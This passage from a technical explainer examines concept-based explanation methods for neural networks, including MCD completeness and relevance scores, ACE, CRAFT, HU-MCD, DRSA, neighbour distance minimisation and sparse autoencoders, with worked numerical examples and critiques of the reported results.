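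The relevances would add up equally well for subspaces chosen at random. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, treat the relation as a special case of a general result that contributions sum to the score whenever the parts rebuild the activations exactly and the rest of the network only computes a weighted sum plus a constant. This holds whatever the parts mean, and Kůr and colleagues say their meaning needs a separate evaluation.

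The sum also includes the complement, which is by far the largest part of the space and has no clear interpretation. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that MCD reaches the full score only because it includes this part. They set the complement to zero in a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on 101 object classes, with five subspaces per class. With the concepts alone, the top class still matched the original network's in 99.4% of test images. But the class probabilities were far off, with an average error of 0.426 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. They attribute this partly to MCD fitting each class's concepts only to images of that class, so the concepts for "bicycle" may represent a photograph of a cat badly.

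### Completeness of the weight vector

The relevances concern one image at a time. To measure how much of a class's decision rule the concepts cover in general, Vielhaben and colleagues split the weight vector *w* in the same way as the activations. Its part in the complement, *w*^⊥, is at right angles to everything in the concepts, so by Pythagoras's theorem |*w*|² is the squared length of *w*^⊥ plus the squared length of the rest. They define completeness as

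η = 1 − |*w*^⊥|² / |*w*|².

For *w* = (2, −1, 1), the squared length is 6 and the part in the complement is (0, 0, 1), so η = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. η is 1 when *w* lies in the space the concepts span together, and 0 when *w* is perpendicular to that space.

The completeness formula uses the weights but not the distribution of the activations, so a completeness of 0.5 does not mean that the concepts account for half the score. Suppose *w* = (1, 1) and the only concept is the line through (1, 0), so η = 0.5. The concept accounts for the whole score if every image has a feature vector of the form (*t*, 0), but for none of it if every feature vector has the form (0, *t*).

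Other measures do take the images into account. Kumar and Ahuja, as well as Kůr and colleagues, discuss an older score that compares the network's classification accuracy with its accuracy when a small trained network rebuilds the activations from the concepts. Kůr and colleagues instead rebuild the activations from the concepts and measure the typical difference between the network's original output scores and those it produces from the rebuilt activations. They call this the fidelity error and prove that it is at most the reconstruction error times a constant that reflects how strongly the last layer can amplify errors.

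They tested the bound on a ResNet-50 with five methods, including PCA and k-means but not MCD. At the final averaged layer, the actual error was about a quarter of the bound, because most of the activation left out by the concepts lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores. So a set of concepts can leave out a lot of the activation without changing the predictions much, and η doesn't measure this.

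### When concepts overlap

The relevances are easy to interpret when the concepts are perpendicular. MCD allows them to lean towards each other, and that can produce misleading scores. Suppose there are two features and two concepts, the lines through

*c*₁ = (1, 0) and *c*₂ = (0.866, 0.5),

which are 30 degrees apart. Let φ = (0, 1) and *w* = (1, 1), so the score without the constant is 1.

1. Only *c*₂ has a vertical component, and it is 0.5, so φ must contain 2*c*₂ = (1.73, 1).
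2. This adds 1.73 in the horizontal direction, where φ has nothing, so the decomposition has to subtract 1.73*c*₁.
3. The parts are φ¹ = (−1.73, 0) and φ² = (1.73, 1).
4. The relevances are *r*¹ = −1.73 and *r*² = 2.73, which sum to 1.

φ has no component along *c*₁, yet a reader would conclude from these scores that the first concept counts strongly against the class and the second strongly in its favour. The scores are large because φ is written as a combination of two similar directions whose contributions largely cancel. At an angle of 10 degrees, the relevances would be −5.67 and 6.67.

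The activation maps have the same problem. The first concept's activation is 1.73, although the whole vector has a length of only 1. SSCCD would measure a 90-degree angle between φ and this concept, which means no match. If the researcher had found only the first concept, φ would fall entirely in the complement and the first concept's relevance would be 0 instead of −1.73. A concept's score can therefore depend on which other concepts the clustering returned.

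The police van photograph shows no sign of strong cancellation, since all five concepts had positive relevances there. Vielhaben and colleagues do not report how often strong cancellation occurs across images. One could easily check this by comparing the sum of the relevances with the sum of their absolute values. In the example above, the two sums are 1 and 4.46.

Overlap also affects the global relevance scores, |*w*ˡ| / |*w*|, which the researchers use to rank the concepts for a class. In the example, *w* = −0.73*c*₁ + 2*c*₂, so the scores are 0.52 and 1.41, and the second concept alone appears to cover 141% of the weight vector. Even when the concepts are perpendicular, it is the squares of the scores that sum to η, not the scores themselves, as the researchers state. With *w* = (1, 1) and concepts along the two axes, each score is 0.71, so the scores sum to 1.41 and their squares sum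 to 1.

The researchers also argue that the angles between two subspaces set limits on the angle between the corresponding parts of *w*. The example contradicts this. The lines are 30 degrees apart, but the two parts of *w* are 150 degrees apart, because one of them points backwards.

### Why disjoint subspaces are not enough

The decomposition is only useful if it is unique, and Vielhaben and colleagues assume for this purpose that any two concepts are disjoint. They report that their experiments never violated this assumption. It isn't sufficient, however. The lines through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at the origin, but the vector (1, 1) has several decompositions:

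- one unit of the first direction and one of the second, with nothing from the third,
- one unit of the third direction alone,
- half a unit of each.

With *w* = (1, 1), the relevances are (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2) or (0.5, 0.5, 1). Each set sums to 2, so checking the completeness relation can't reveal the problem.

The method needs the stronger condition of independence, which the concepts for a single class probably meet. Near-failures of independence are a more likely problem, because they cause large scores that cancel each other.

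One remedy is to make the concepts perpendicular. A variant called MCD-SSC-ortho starts with the concept that gives the highest η. It then rotates each remaining concept until it is perpendicular to those already chosen, keeps the one that raises η most, and repeats. In the two-line example, *c*₂ alone gives an η of 0.93 and *c*₁ alone gives 0.5, so the algorithm starts with *c*₂. It then rotates *c*₁ to (0.5, −0.866), and the relevances are 0.68 and 0.32, with no cancellation.

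Rotation makes the relevances simple to read, but the rotated concept is 60 degrees from the line that the clustering found, so it may no longer represent the same thing. When Vielhaben and colleagues inspected the results on real images, they saw one broad concept per class, while the others were barely active. They suspect that concepts such as a dog's head and its fur are naturally related, and that forcing them apart destroys the relation.

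### Measuring the distance between concepts

Two subspaces with several dimensions have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The first principal angle between a floor and a wall is 0 degrees, because they share the line where they meet, and the second is 90 degrees.

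In 2022, Vielhaben and colleagues combined the angles into the Grassmann distance,

√(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_m²),

where *m* is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the angles are in radians. They found four concepts for each of four vehicle classes in VGG16, and four more for the classes pooled together, then compared all 20. The wheel concepts were close to one another, as were the backgrounds, and the two groups were well apart. A wheel concept from one class also picked out wheels in photographs from the others. This suggests that the network represents wheels in much the same way for all these vehicles, although the researchers named the concepts by looking at them.

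This distance grows with the dimension of the subspaces. If all the principal angles are 60 degrees, two lines are 1.05 apart and two four-dimensional subspaces are 2.09 apart. MCD corrects for this by dividing by √*m*:

Δ = √((θ₁² + … + θ_m²) / *m*).

The result is a kind of average angle, which is 0 if one subspace contains the other and π/2 (about 1.57) if they are perpendicular. Principal angles never exceed π/2, although Vielhaben and colleagues give π as the upper limit.

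### The ten-class comparison

The main comparison of the methods used ResNet50v2 and ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra, golden retriever and police van. For each class, every method returned as many concepts as were needed for an η of 0.5. The table gives averages over the classes, and the totals are approximate because each is the product of two averages.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Scaled Grassmann distance |
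|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.19 |
| The same, made perpendicular | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.57 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.83 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 1.57 |

The typical angle between two concepts is 68 degrees with subspace clustering and 48 degrees with k-means, which agrees with the researchers' impression of the k-means prototypes. But a larger angle is not always better. PCA and the perpendicular variant have the largest possible angle by construction, and the researchers found the concepts from these two methods the least informative.

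The average can also hide a close match. The floor and the wall share a whole line, yet their scaled distance is 1.11, not far below MCD's 1.19. The smallest principal angle matters most for the cancellation problem, but the table doesn't include it. Two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space would be about 1.45 apart, so MCD's concepts for a class, at 1.19, overlap more than chance would predict. This overlap is natural for parts of the same object, but it makes cancellation more likely.

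### Is MCD more concise?

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude from the number of concepts that MCD gives more concise explanations than PCA. But PCA covers the weight vector more efficiently when measured by the total dimensions in the table.

The number of concepts alone is easy to manipulate. A researcher could sort the 147 PCA directions into five arbitrary groups and call each one a concept, which would match MCD's concept count and completeness with fewer dimensions. η depends only on the space that the concepts span together, so merging them all into one or dividing the same space differently leaves η unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure whether the clustering found the right groups.

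Vielhaben and colleagues recognise that one concept with enough dimensions could cover almost anything, so they also report dimensions and distances. They argue for MCD on the grounds that a person can understand five subspaces more easily than 147 directions. That is plausible if each subspace looks like one thing, but Grobrügge and colleagues object that this is not always clear to a reader.

A random subspace gives a baseline for judging an η of 0.5. In a space with *F* dimensions, a random subspace with *k* dimensions covers on average a share *k*/*F* of any fixed vector's squared length, because *F* perpendicular directions together cover all of it and each random direction covers the same share on average. For 212 out of 2,048 dimensions, the expected η is 0.10. MCD's η is about five times that, so its subspaces are related to the class. PCA's η is about seven times the 0.07 expected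 by chance for its 147 dimensions.

Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because the concepts come from images of the class, and training makes those images' activations point towards the class's weight vector. A stricter test would group the same feature vectors at random and fit a subspace to each group. If those subspaces did as well, the clustering would not explain the η of 0.5.

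At the other extreme, the line through *w* gives η = 1 with a single dimension. Kumar and Ahuja use this as their example of a perfectly faithful explanation, in which each class's only concept is its weight vector. This explanation reproduces every score exactly, but it amounts only to "this image looks like a police van to the network". A low η indicates that the concepts leave out much of the decision rule, but a high η does not show that they are meaningful or that the network treats them as separate units. Vielhaben and colleagues sought evidence of that kind by also removing concepts from the images and measuring the loss of accuracy.

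### Comparing networks at five concepts

Vielhaben and colleagues also used completeness to compare networks. For the beach wagon class, five concepts reached an η of 0.89 in a ResNet-50 with its original training, 0.49 in ResNet50v2, and 0.84 in Swin-T, a vision transformer. The difference between the two ResNets held across the ten classes. Three concepts in the original ResNet-50 had a higher η than thirty in ResNet50v2, although the thirty covered a much larger part of the feature space.

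The researchers conclude that the newer training gave ResNet50v2 a richer feature space. But the difference could also come from the weights. A class's weight vector also has to produce low scores for photographs of other classes, and it may do so using directions in which beach wagons hardly vary. Concepts found using only images of beach wagons would miss those directions, and η would be low even if the activations for beach wagons were quite simple. Measuring the fidelity error separately on images of the class and on other images would help distinguish these explanations.

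The prototypes don't settle the matter, because the researchers first call the original ResNet-50's concepts narrower than those of the other two networks, but in their summary call ResNet50v2's concepts the narrow ones. The transformer's value isn't directly comparable either, because its layer has only 768 features. A random 212-dimensional subspace would reach an η of 0.28 there, compared with 0.10 in the ResNets.

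### Only the last layer has exact relevances

Researchers can compute activation maps at any layer, even for networks that have no classes. The relevance formula requires that only averaging and weighted sums follow the chosen layer. This is true of the last layer of ResNets, Inception networks and transformers such as Swin-T, but not of transformers that classify an image from a single special vector, because their score isn't a weighted sum over the cells. Even in the last layer, the formula explains a class's raw score and not its probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes.

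When the rest of the network is non-linear, a concept's contribution is no longer well defined. Suppose two concepts have activations *a* and *b*, and the rest of the network computes the score max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). If *a* = *b* = 1, the score is 1. Each concept contributes 0 if we measure the change in score from adding it to an empty input, but 1 if we measure the drop from removing it from the full input. The second method gives a total contribution of 2, although the score is only 1. For a linear layer, both methods give *r*ˡ.

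Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the later layers with a linear approximation near the given image, but they did not test this. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on how much the contributions can differ from the score when the remaining function is curved. In their experiments with a non-linear way of rebuilding the activations, this limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it guarantees very little in practice.

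The restriction may also lose detail. In the second-to-last block of layers of a ResNet-50, SSCCD found separate police van concepts for the car body, the emergency lights and the tyres. In the last block, one concept covered the whole upper part of the van and some of the buildings behind it. Part of the difference may arise because the last block's maps are enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid, while the earlier block's are enlarged from a 14 by 14 grid.

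## Clustering image segments instead of grid cells

An MCD activation map starts as one number per grid cell. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, each of the 49 cells corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so if a wheel straddles four squares, those squares also contain road and bodywork. Enlarging the map doesn't add detail finer than the grid. Grobrügge and colleagues argue that the resulting regions are block-like and ambiguous and may not match any object or part. Their method, HU-MCD (human-understandable multi-dimensional concept discovery), cuts each photograph into segments and clusters one feature vector per segment.

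Using segments creates a different problem, because a segment can have any shape but a convolutional network accepts only complete rectangles of a fixed size. The method therefore has to replace the rest of the picture with something. Two earlier methods, ACE and CRAFT, handled this in ways that distort the picture.

### ACE: padded and stretched superpixels

ACE (automated concept-based explanation) is the 2019 method of Ghorbani and colleagues. It finds the concepts of one class in five steps.

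1. The SLIC algorithm divides 50 photographs into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colours. It runs k-means on five numbers per pixel, three for colour and two for position. ACE applies it three times to each photograph, for 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. This gives about 7,250 segments.
2. ACE resizes each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the surroundings with grey.
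3. The network processes each padded segment, and k-means sorts the activations at one late layer into 25 clusters.
4. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It then drops clusters that were small or came from few photographs, such as a patch of grass from a single picture.
5. A measure called TCAV estimates each concept's importance. It finds a direction that separates the activations of the concept's segments from those of random images. The score is the share of the class's photographs whose class score rises when their activations move slightly in that direction.

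Resizing the segments distorts their shape and scale. A lamp post five times as tall as it is wide becomes a square, and a square segment that covers an eightieth of the picture grows about ninefold in each direction. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the resizing works well in practice, but that their similarity measure works best with networks that are robust to changes in scale and proportion. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the padded and stretched segments are unlike the images the network normally processes. They also note that SLIC doesn't use the network to choose segments, so the segments may not match anything the network represents.

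The distortion doesn't always prevent recognition. Ghorbani and colleagues scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts over blank images. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class. Superpixels are also still in use. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) combines SLIC with TCAV to measure how sensitive a network is to concepts in particular regions.

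### CRAFT: factorising square crops

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grey filling by using random square crops enlarged to the input size. Many networks train on such crops, so the enlarged pieces resemble their training images. The method uses every image the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the human labels.

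For each crop, CRAFT averages the grid of activations into one vector. It stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and neither U nor W may contain a negative number. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Suppose the two concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains 2 units of the first and 1 of the second.

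With non-negative matrix factorisation, a crop can contain several concepts, whereas ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster. The concepts and their weights are never negative, so the concepts can't cancel each other as overlapping MCD subspaces can. The method requires a layer whose activations are never negative, and the factorisation is generally not unique, so the same crops can yield different concepts.

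Late layers can also merge several of a class's concepts into one that is hard to interpret. To split such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the concepts' coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how much of the variation in the class score involves that concept. In one example, a network mistook an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people with shovels.

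Crops still discard an object's size, and their edges cut through objects. A square around a wheel also contains some road and bumper, and averaging over the crop mixes their activations with the wheel's before factorisation. CRAFT can separate wheel from road only if their proportions vary from crop to crop.

### HU-MCD step by step

HU-MCD replaces the crops with segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM encodes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and predicts a mask marking the pixels of the thing the prompt indicates (*Segment Anything*, 2023).

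1. SAM segments 400 training photographs of a class. For each photograph, HU-MCD takes the finest division available and keeps every mask that covers at least 1% of the picture. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 500 pixels, or half a grid cell.
2. The network processes each segment separately with masked convolutions, which ignore the hidden part of the picture. This gives one feature vector per segment.
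3. Sparse subspace clustering groups the vectors. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per photograph, and Grobrügge and colleagues count a cluster as a concept only if it has more than 50 segments.
4. PCA turns each cluster into a subspace, and the MCD formulas give every segment an activation and a relevance for each concept. Each segment goes to the concept with the highest activation, and the segments with the highest activations serve as prototypes.

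The rule for the number of clusters is less arbitrary than ACE's fixed 25, but it depends on SAM rather than the network's activations. A photograph of a car with four visible wheels adds four segments for one concept, while a concept that appears in only one photograph in ten adds a tenth of a segment to the average number of segments per photograph.

Working with segments also weakens one of MCD's guarantees. In MCD, a concept's heatmap averages to its relevance for the whole photograph. HU-MCD runs each segment through the entire network, including its non-linear layers. A segment's concept relevances still add up to that segment's score, but the segments' scores need not add up, or average, to the photograph's score. For example, a part of the network that responds only to a wheel and a road together won't respond to either segment alone.

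### How masked convolutions work

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) developed the masking technique in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* because grey and black fillings mislead convolutional networks. For example, scattered squares can make a photograph look like a crossword. They hid increasing numbers of random 16 by 16 squares in ImageNet photographs and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy. Its average accuracy over the whole range was 0.24 with grey squares and 0.58 with masked convolutions. The difference was smaller when they hid SLIC segments instead of squares, with averages of 0.42 for grey filling and 0.54 for masked convolutions.

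The outline of a mask can also reveal the object it covers. For example, a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't reliably fix this, because the model may restore the hidden object.

Masked convolutions pass the mask through the network together with the image. At each convolutional layer, the method does the following.

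1. It sets all hidden values to zero.
2. It fills a band just outside the visible region with the average of the neighbouring visible values, and continues outwards until the band is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. It applies the filter, and marks as visible every output that depends on at least one visible input.

The band prevents false edges. Suppose a row contains the values 6 and 8, followed by a hidden part, and a filter subtracts each value from the one to its right. If the hidden part is filled with zeros, the filter's output shows a drop of 8 at the boundary. The band makes the next value 8 as well, so the difference is 0. The averaging step at the end of the network counts only the visible cells, so a segment's small size doesn't by itself weaken its vector.

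Grobrügge and colleagues change this procedure at the first layer by giving the convolution the unmasked image and applying the mask only afterwards. SAM's masks follow the edges of objects closely, so masking the input first would surround a tyre with a band of tyre colours and hide its outline. The filters in a ResNet-50's first layer are 7 by 7 pixels, so they pick up a narrow strip of the surroundings, which is enough to detect where the tyre ends.

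The same strip would be a problem for a large background segment. The sky around an aeroplane has an aeroplane-shaped hole, and a strip along the hole's edge would show the network the aeroplane's outline. If a mask covers more than 25% of the picture, HU-MCD therefore shrinks it by the width of the filter. This rule treats any large segment as background, so a dog's head that fills more than a quarter of a close-up would also lose its outline. Grobrügge and colleagues call the strategy pragmatic and concede that it isn't flawless.

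The two methods treat outlines differently because they serve different purposes. Balasubramanian and Feizi want to remove an object completely, so any trace of its outline is an error. HU-MCD keeps the object and removes everything else, so the outline is part of the input the network is meant to receive.

Masked convolutions may matter less for HU-MCD than these results suggest. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested a ResNet-50 trained with the newer procedure used for ResNet50v2, which includes partly greyed images. On average, it performed about as well with grey or black filling as with masked convolutions, though the shape of the mask still influenced its predictions. Grobrügge and colleagues took their weights from the same software library as ResNet50v2, so their network may have been trained similarly.

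### The dispute over human segmentation

Vielhaben and colleagues warned against pushing concepts towards human categories by adding terms to a method's objective that reward interpretability. HU-MCD adds no such term, but SAM has a similar effect because it determines which pieces of a picture can become examples of a concept. Grobrügge and colleagues report that people found HU-MCD's concepts easier to tell apart than those of MCD and ACE, and they attribute this to SAM's training on masks that people had annotated. If they are right, the improvement comes from the segmentation model and is weak evidence about the network under study.

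HU-MCD has the advantage of clustering segments by the network's own activations. SAM draws the boundaries, but two segments share a concept only if the network represents them in a related way. The method can also find concepts that nobody asked about. For the tailed frog class, it returned a concept of human hands, which suggests that photographs of these frogs often show someone holding them. An auditor would want to know whether the network relies on the hands to recognize the frog.

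Grobrügge and colleagues argue that HU-MCD, unlike ACE, has a completeness relation that can account for information lost during concept discovery, but they don't answer the warning directly. The relation does account for some kinds of loss. Suppose a network has three features, for wheels, for roads and for wheels touching a road, and a class has the weight vector (1, 0, 1). Isolated wheels produce (1, 0, 0) and isolated roads produce (0, 1, 0). The concepts miss the third feature, so the completeness η is 0.5. A reader can tell that half of the decision rule is missing, but not what the missing half is.

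Completeness can't show that the network divides images where SAM does. Suppose another network has two features, and every photograph of a van produces some multiple of (1, 1), so the network represents the van as a unit. Windows shown alone produce (1, 0.2), and doors shown alone produce (0.2, 1). If the weight vector is (1, 1), these two concepts have an η of 1 because together they span the space. The formulas would assign half of the score to each concept, even though their contributions always vary together in photographs of whole vans. A single concept along (1, 1) would also have an η of 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either account.

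As a control, researchers could cut the photographs into random jigsaw pieces of the same sizes as SAM's segments and run the rest of HU-MCD unchanged. If η stayed the same, it would not be evidence in favour of SAM's boundaries. They could also cluster SAM's segments with the activations of an untrained network. If people recognised those concepts just as easily, the segmentation would be the main reason people recognise them. Grobrügge and colleagues report better results for HU-MCD than for ACE and MCD when they delete and insert concepts, but Kumar and Ahuja dispute that deletion tests measure faithfulness properly.

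### Boundaries from the network itself

Another approach is to form superpixels from the network's activations instead of from colours, as *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) does with k-means. The number of clusters and the depth of the layer determine how fine the segments are. Their boundaries reflect distinctions that the network makes, but may not follow the edges a person would draw.

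*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) also takes its segments from the network's own layers. It then passes each segment through the network again with zeros everywhere else, because the original activations could mix in information from outside the segment. The zeros are a form of the artificial filling that HU-MCD is designed to avoid. Any method that isolates segments also removes their surroundings. The network normally processes a wheel as part of a car, so the vector for a wheel on its own may differ from anything the network computes when it classifies the photograph.

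Segments of either kind may also be too coarse. *ConceptScope* (2025) criticises HU-MCD for missing textures, colours and subtypes of objects. It says that for aeroplanes, HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while ConceptScope's sparse autoencoder distinguishes commercial from military aircraft and landing from flying. The comparison favours the paper's own method, but HU-MCD's cluster rule makes the criticism plausible. If a typical photograph has one segment each for the body, the tail and the sky, the rule allows three clusters, which is too few to separate two kinds of aeroplane as well. Using more clusters might therefore recover some subtypes without changing the segmentation. It would help less with a property such as colour, because segments of many different objects can share a colour and the clustering assigns each segment to only one concept.

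## Other ways to divide activations into concepts

Clustering puts each vector or segment into a single group. Other methods divide the activation space itself, or write each activation as a sum of learned directions, so one activation can contain several concepts. They differ mainly in what they optimise: relevance to a class score, independence between subspaces, accurate reconstruction, or clear separation between kinds of image region.

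### Subspaces that matter for a prediction

MCD finds its subspaces before computing their relevance, so a concept can recur in the data without affecting the score. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) instead choose the subspaces by their relevance.

They begin with an attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that fed it. Dividing a feature's relevance by its activation gives its relevance per unit of activation. The list of these values is the context vector *c*. If the columns of U_k are perpendicular basis vectors of length 1 for subspace *k*, the relevance of that subspace is

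R_k = (U_kᵀφ) · (U_kᵀ*c*).

In the last layer, *c* is the class's weight vector, and the formula gives MCD's relevance for perpendicular concepts. In earlier layers, a concept's contribution can be defined in more than one way, so the subspaces depend on the attribution method.

The simpler of their two analyses, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), looks for one subspace with the highest average relevance:

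maximise the average of (Uᵀφ) · (Uᵀ*c*), with UᵀU = I.

The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of the average of φ*c*ᵀ + *c*φᵀ. If *c* equals φ, this is PCA without subtracting the mean. Suppose two images have activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the score depends only on the second feature, so *c* = (0, 1). PCA selects the first feature because it varies more, while PRCA selects the second.

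Optimizing the objective can also produce a direction with more relevance than the whole activation. For the first image alone, the best direction is about (0.58, 0.81) and has a relevance of 2.08, while the whole activation has a relevance of 1. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −1.08, so contributions can cancel even between perpendicular concepts.

To separate several concepts, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) rotates the activation space and divides it into K perpendicular subspaces. It uses generalised means,

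M_p(*t*₁, …, *t*_m) = ((*t*₁^p + … + *t*_m^p) / *m*)^(1/p),

and looks for the rotation that maximises

M₀.₅ over subspaces *k* of [M₂ over activations *n* of max(0, R_k,n)].

The inner mean favours subspaces with high relevance for a few activations, so relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. The outer mean favours similar scores across subspaces, so two subspaces that score 4 each give 4, while scores of 8 and 0 give 2. The problem has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step.

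For the basketball class in VGG16, DRSA separated the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. SSCCD found similar clusters for the same class, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods have such different objectives.

Chormai and colleagues tested the subspaces by removing image patches in order of relevance and measuring how quickly the class score fell. They scored each method by the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. With four subspaces in VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81, random subspaces scored 4.07, and an explanation without any division scored 5.97. Dividing the space at random therefore gave more than half of DRSA's improvement over no division.

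The most informative baseline is a version of DRSA that replaces *c* with the activation itself and so does not use the network's response. It scored 3.20 in VGG16. Across six combinations of network and attribution method, DRSA did better in five and was never worse, but three of those five differences were smaller than the largest error bar. In NFNet-F0, the most modern network tested, both versions scored 1.96, so the evidence that relevance improves the division is fairly weak for that network.

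The method may still help an auditor find a misleading feature and reduce its effect. VGG16 recognises cartons partly by watermarks in Chinese characters, and one of the four carton subspaces captured these watermarks. When Chormai and colleagues added watermarks to a quarter of the images of objects similar to cartons, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but that requires knowing about the watermark beforehand.

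### Subspaces that vary independently

Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) finds subspaces without using class scores or labels. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the idea that many properties take one value at a time. The previous word in a sentence can be "the" or "under", but not both. The day of the week is another such property, with seven possible values. A network can represent a property's values with overlapping directions in one small subspace, because they never occur together. Properties that do occur together, such as the previous word and the topic, would interfere with each other unless they had separate subspaces.

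NDM applies an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the activations, and cuts the new coordinates into blocks. Each block is a subspace. If ψₙ = Qφₙ and ψₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is its part in block *s*, the method solves

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ |ψₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ψₙ*⁽ˢ⁾|,

where *n*\* is the nearest other activation within that block. Q can't reduce the distances by shrinking the data, because rotations and reflections preserve length.

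Suppose two independent properties each take ten equally likely values, and each has its own axis. In a sample of 50 activations, a given activation has a 99% chance of sharing its exact position on one axis with at least one other. After the axes are rotated by an arbitrary angle, each coordinate mixes both properties and can take 100 different values, so this chance falls to 39%. The original axes therefore give smaller neighbour distances.

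The same argument can be put in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out a variable's values are. The total correlation between subspaces is

C = H(ψ⁽¹⁾) + … + H(ψ⁽ˢ⁾) − H(ψ⁽¹⁾, …, ψ⁽ˢ⁾),

and it is zero when they are independent. Rotation leaves the last term unchanged, so reducing the entropy of the individual subspaces also reduces C. Neighbour distances provide an estimate of entropy, but the estimate uses their logarithm, and NDM minimises the distances themselves. Huang and Hahn accordingly call the connection heuristic.

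The matrix Q can't determine how large the blocks should be, so NDM starts with small, equal blocks and estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If this value divided by the pair's total dimension exceeds a threshold, NDM merges the two blocks and continues training. In an artificial network with 40 features in two groups, it recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. The result was close but imperfect with more features and groups.

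Huang and Hahn ran a test on a real model, GPT-2 Small, because earlier researchers had worked out how it performs two tasks. One is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to give a plausible final year for a war that began in 1732. Huang and Hahn replaced the part of an activation that lies in one subspace with its value from an altered sentence, such as one with a different starting year, and measured the change in the output. If a subspace holds the starting year, replacing its part should have a large effect and replacing the others should have little.

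In the year test, replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and no other subspace lowered it by more than 5.4.

Huang and Hahn used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. It is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when one subspace accounts for the whole effect. They averaged it over five tests and three versions of the effect: unadjusted, per dimension and per unit of variance. The adjustments prevent a method from scoring well just by making one subspace very large or giving it most of the variance.

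| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM, best settings | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder directions | 0.56 |
| PCA, two arrangements | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The score of 0.71 somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers chose the best of 24 settings using the same tests. The 24 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 and averaged 0.63, though 22 of them beat the sparse autoencoder clusters. The best settings scored only 0.61 when the training text was similar to GPT-2's own training data.

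The researchers also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the models a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked which field the prize was in. A model could copy "Literature" from the text or recall the correct answer, "Physics". In Qwen, changing one 256-dimensional subspace disrupted recall but not copying, and another subspace with 64 dimensions mattered for copying. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 tests because nobody knows in detail how these models perform the task.

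Huang and Hahn list as a limitation that the partition is coarse. In the language models, the blocks start with 32 dimensions and can only grow. A property with few possible values, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, may need far fewer dimensions and would have to share a block with something else. The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular. The researchers found no clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces.

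### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead of subspaces. It learns a dictionary D with many more directions than the layer has features, and an encoder that turns each activation φ into a list of coefficients *z*, called its code. A common training objective is

minimise |φ − *z*D|² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation from the dictionary, and the second keeps most coefficients at zero. In the earlier invented example, mushrooms have the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and water towers have (0.8, 0, 0.6). The activation (1.6, 1.2, 0) is twice the mushroom direction, so the ideal code is (2, 0). But the dot products with the two directions are 2 and 1.28 because the directions overlap, so the encoder needs a way to suppress the second value.

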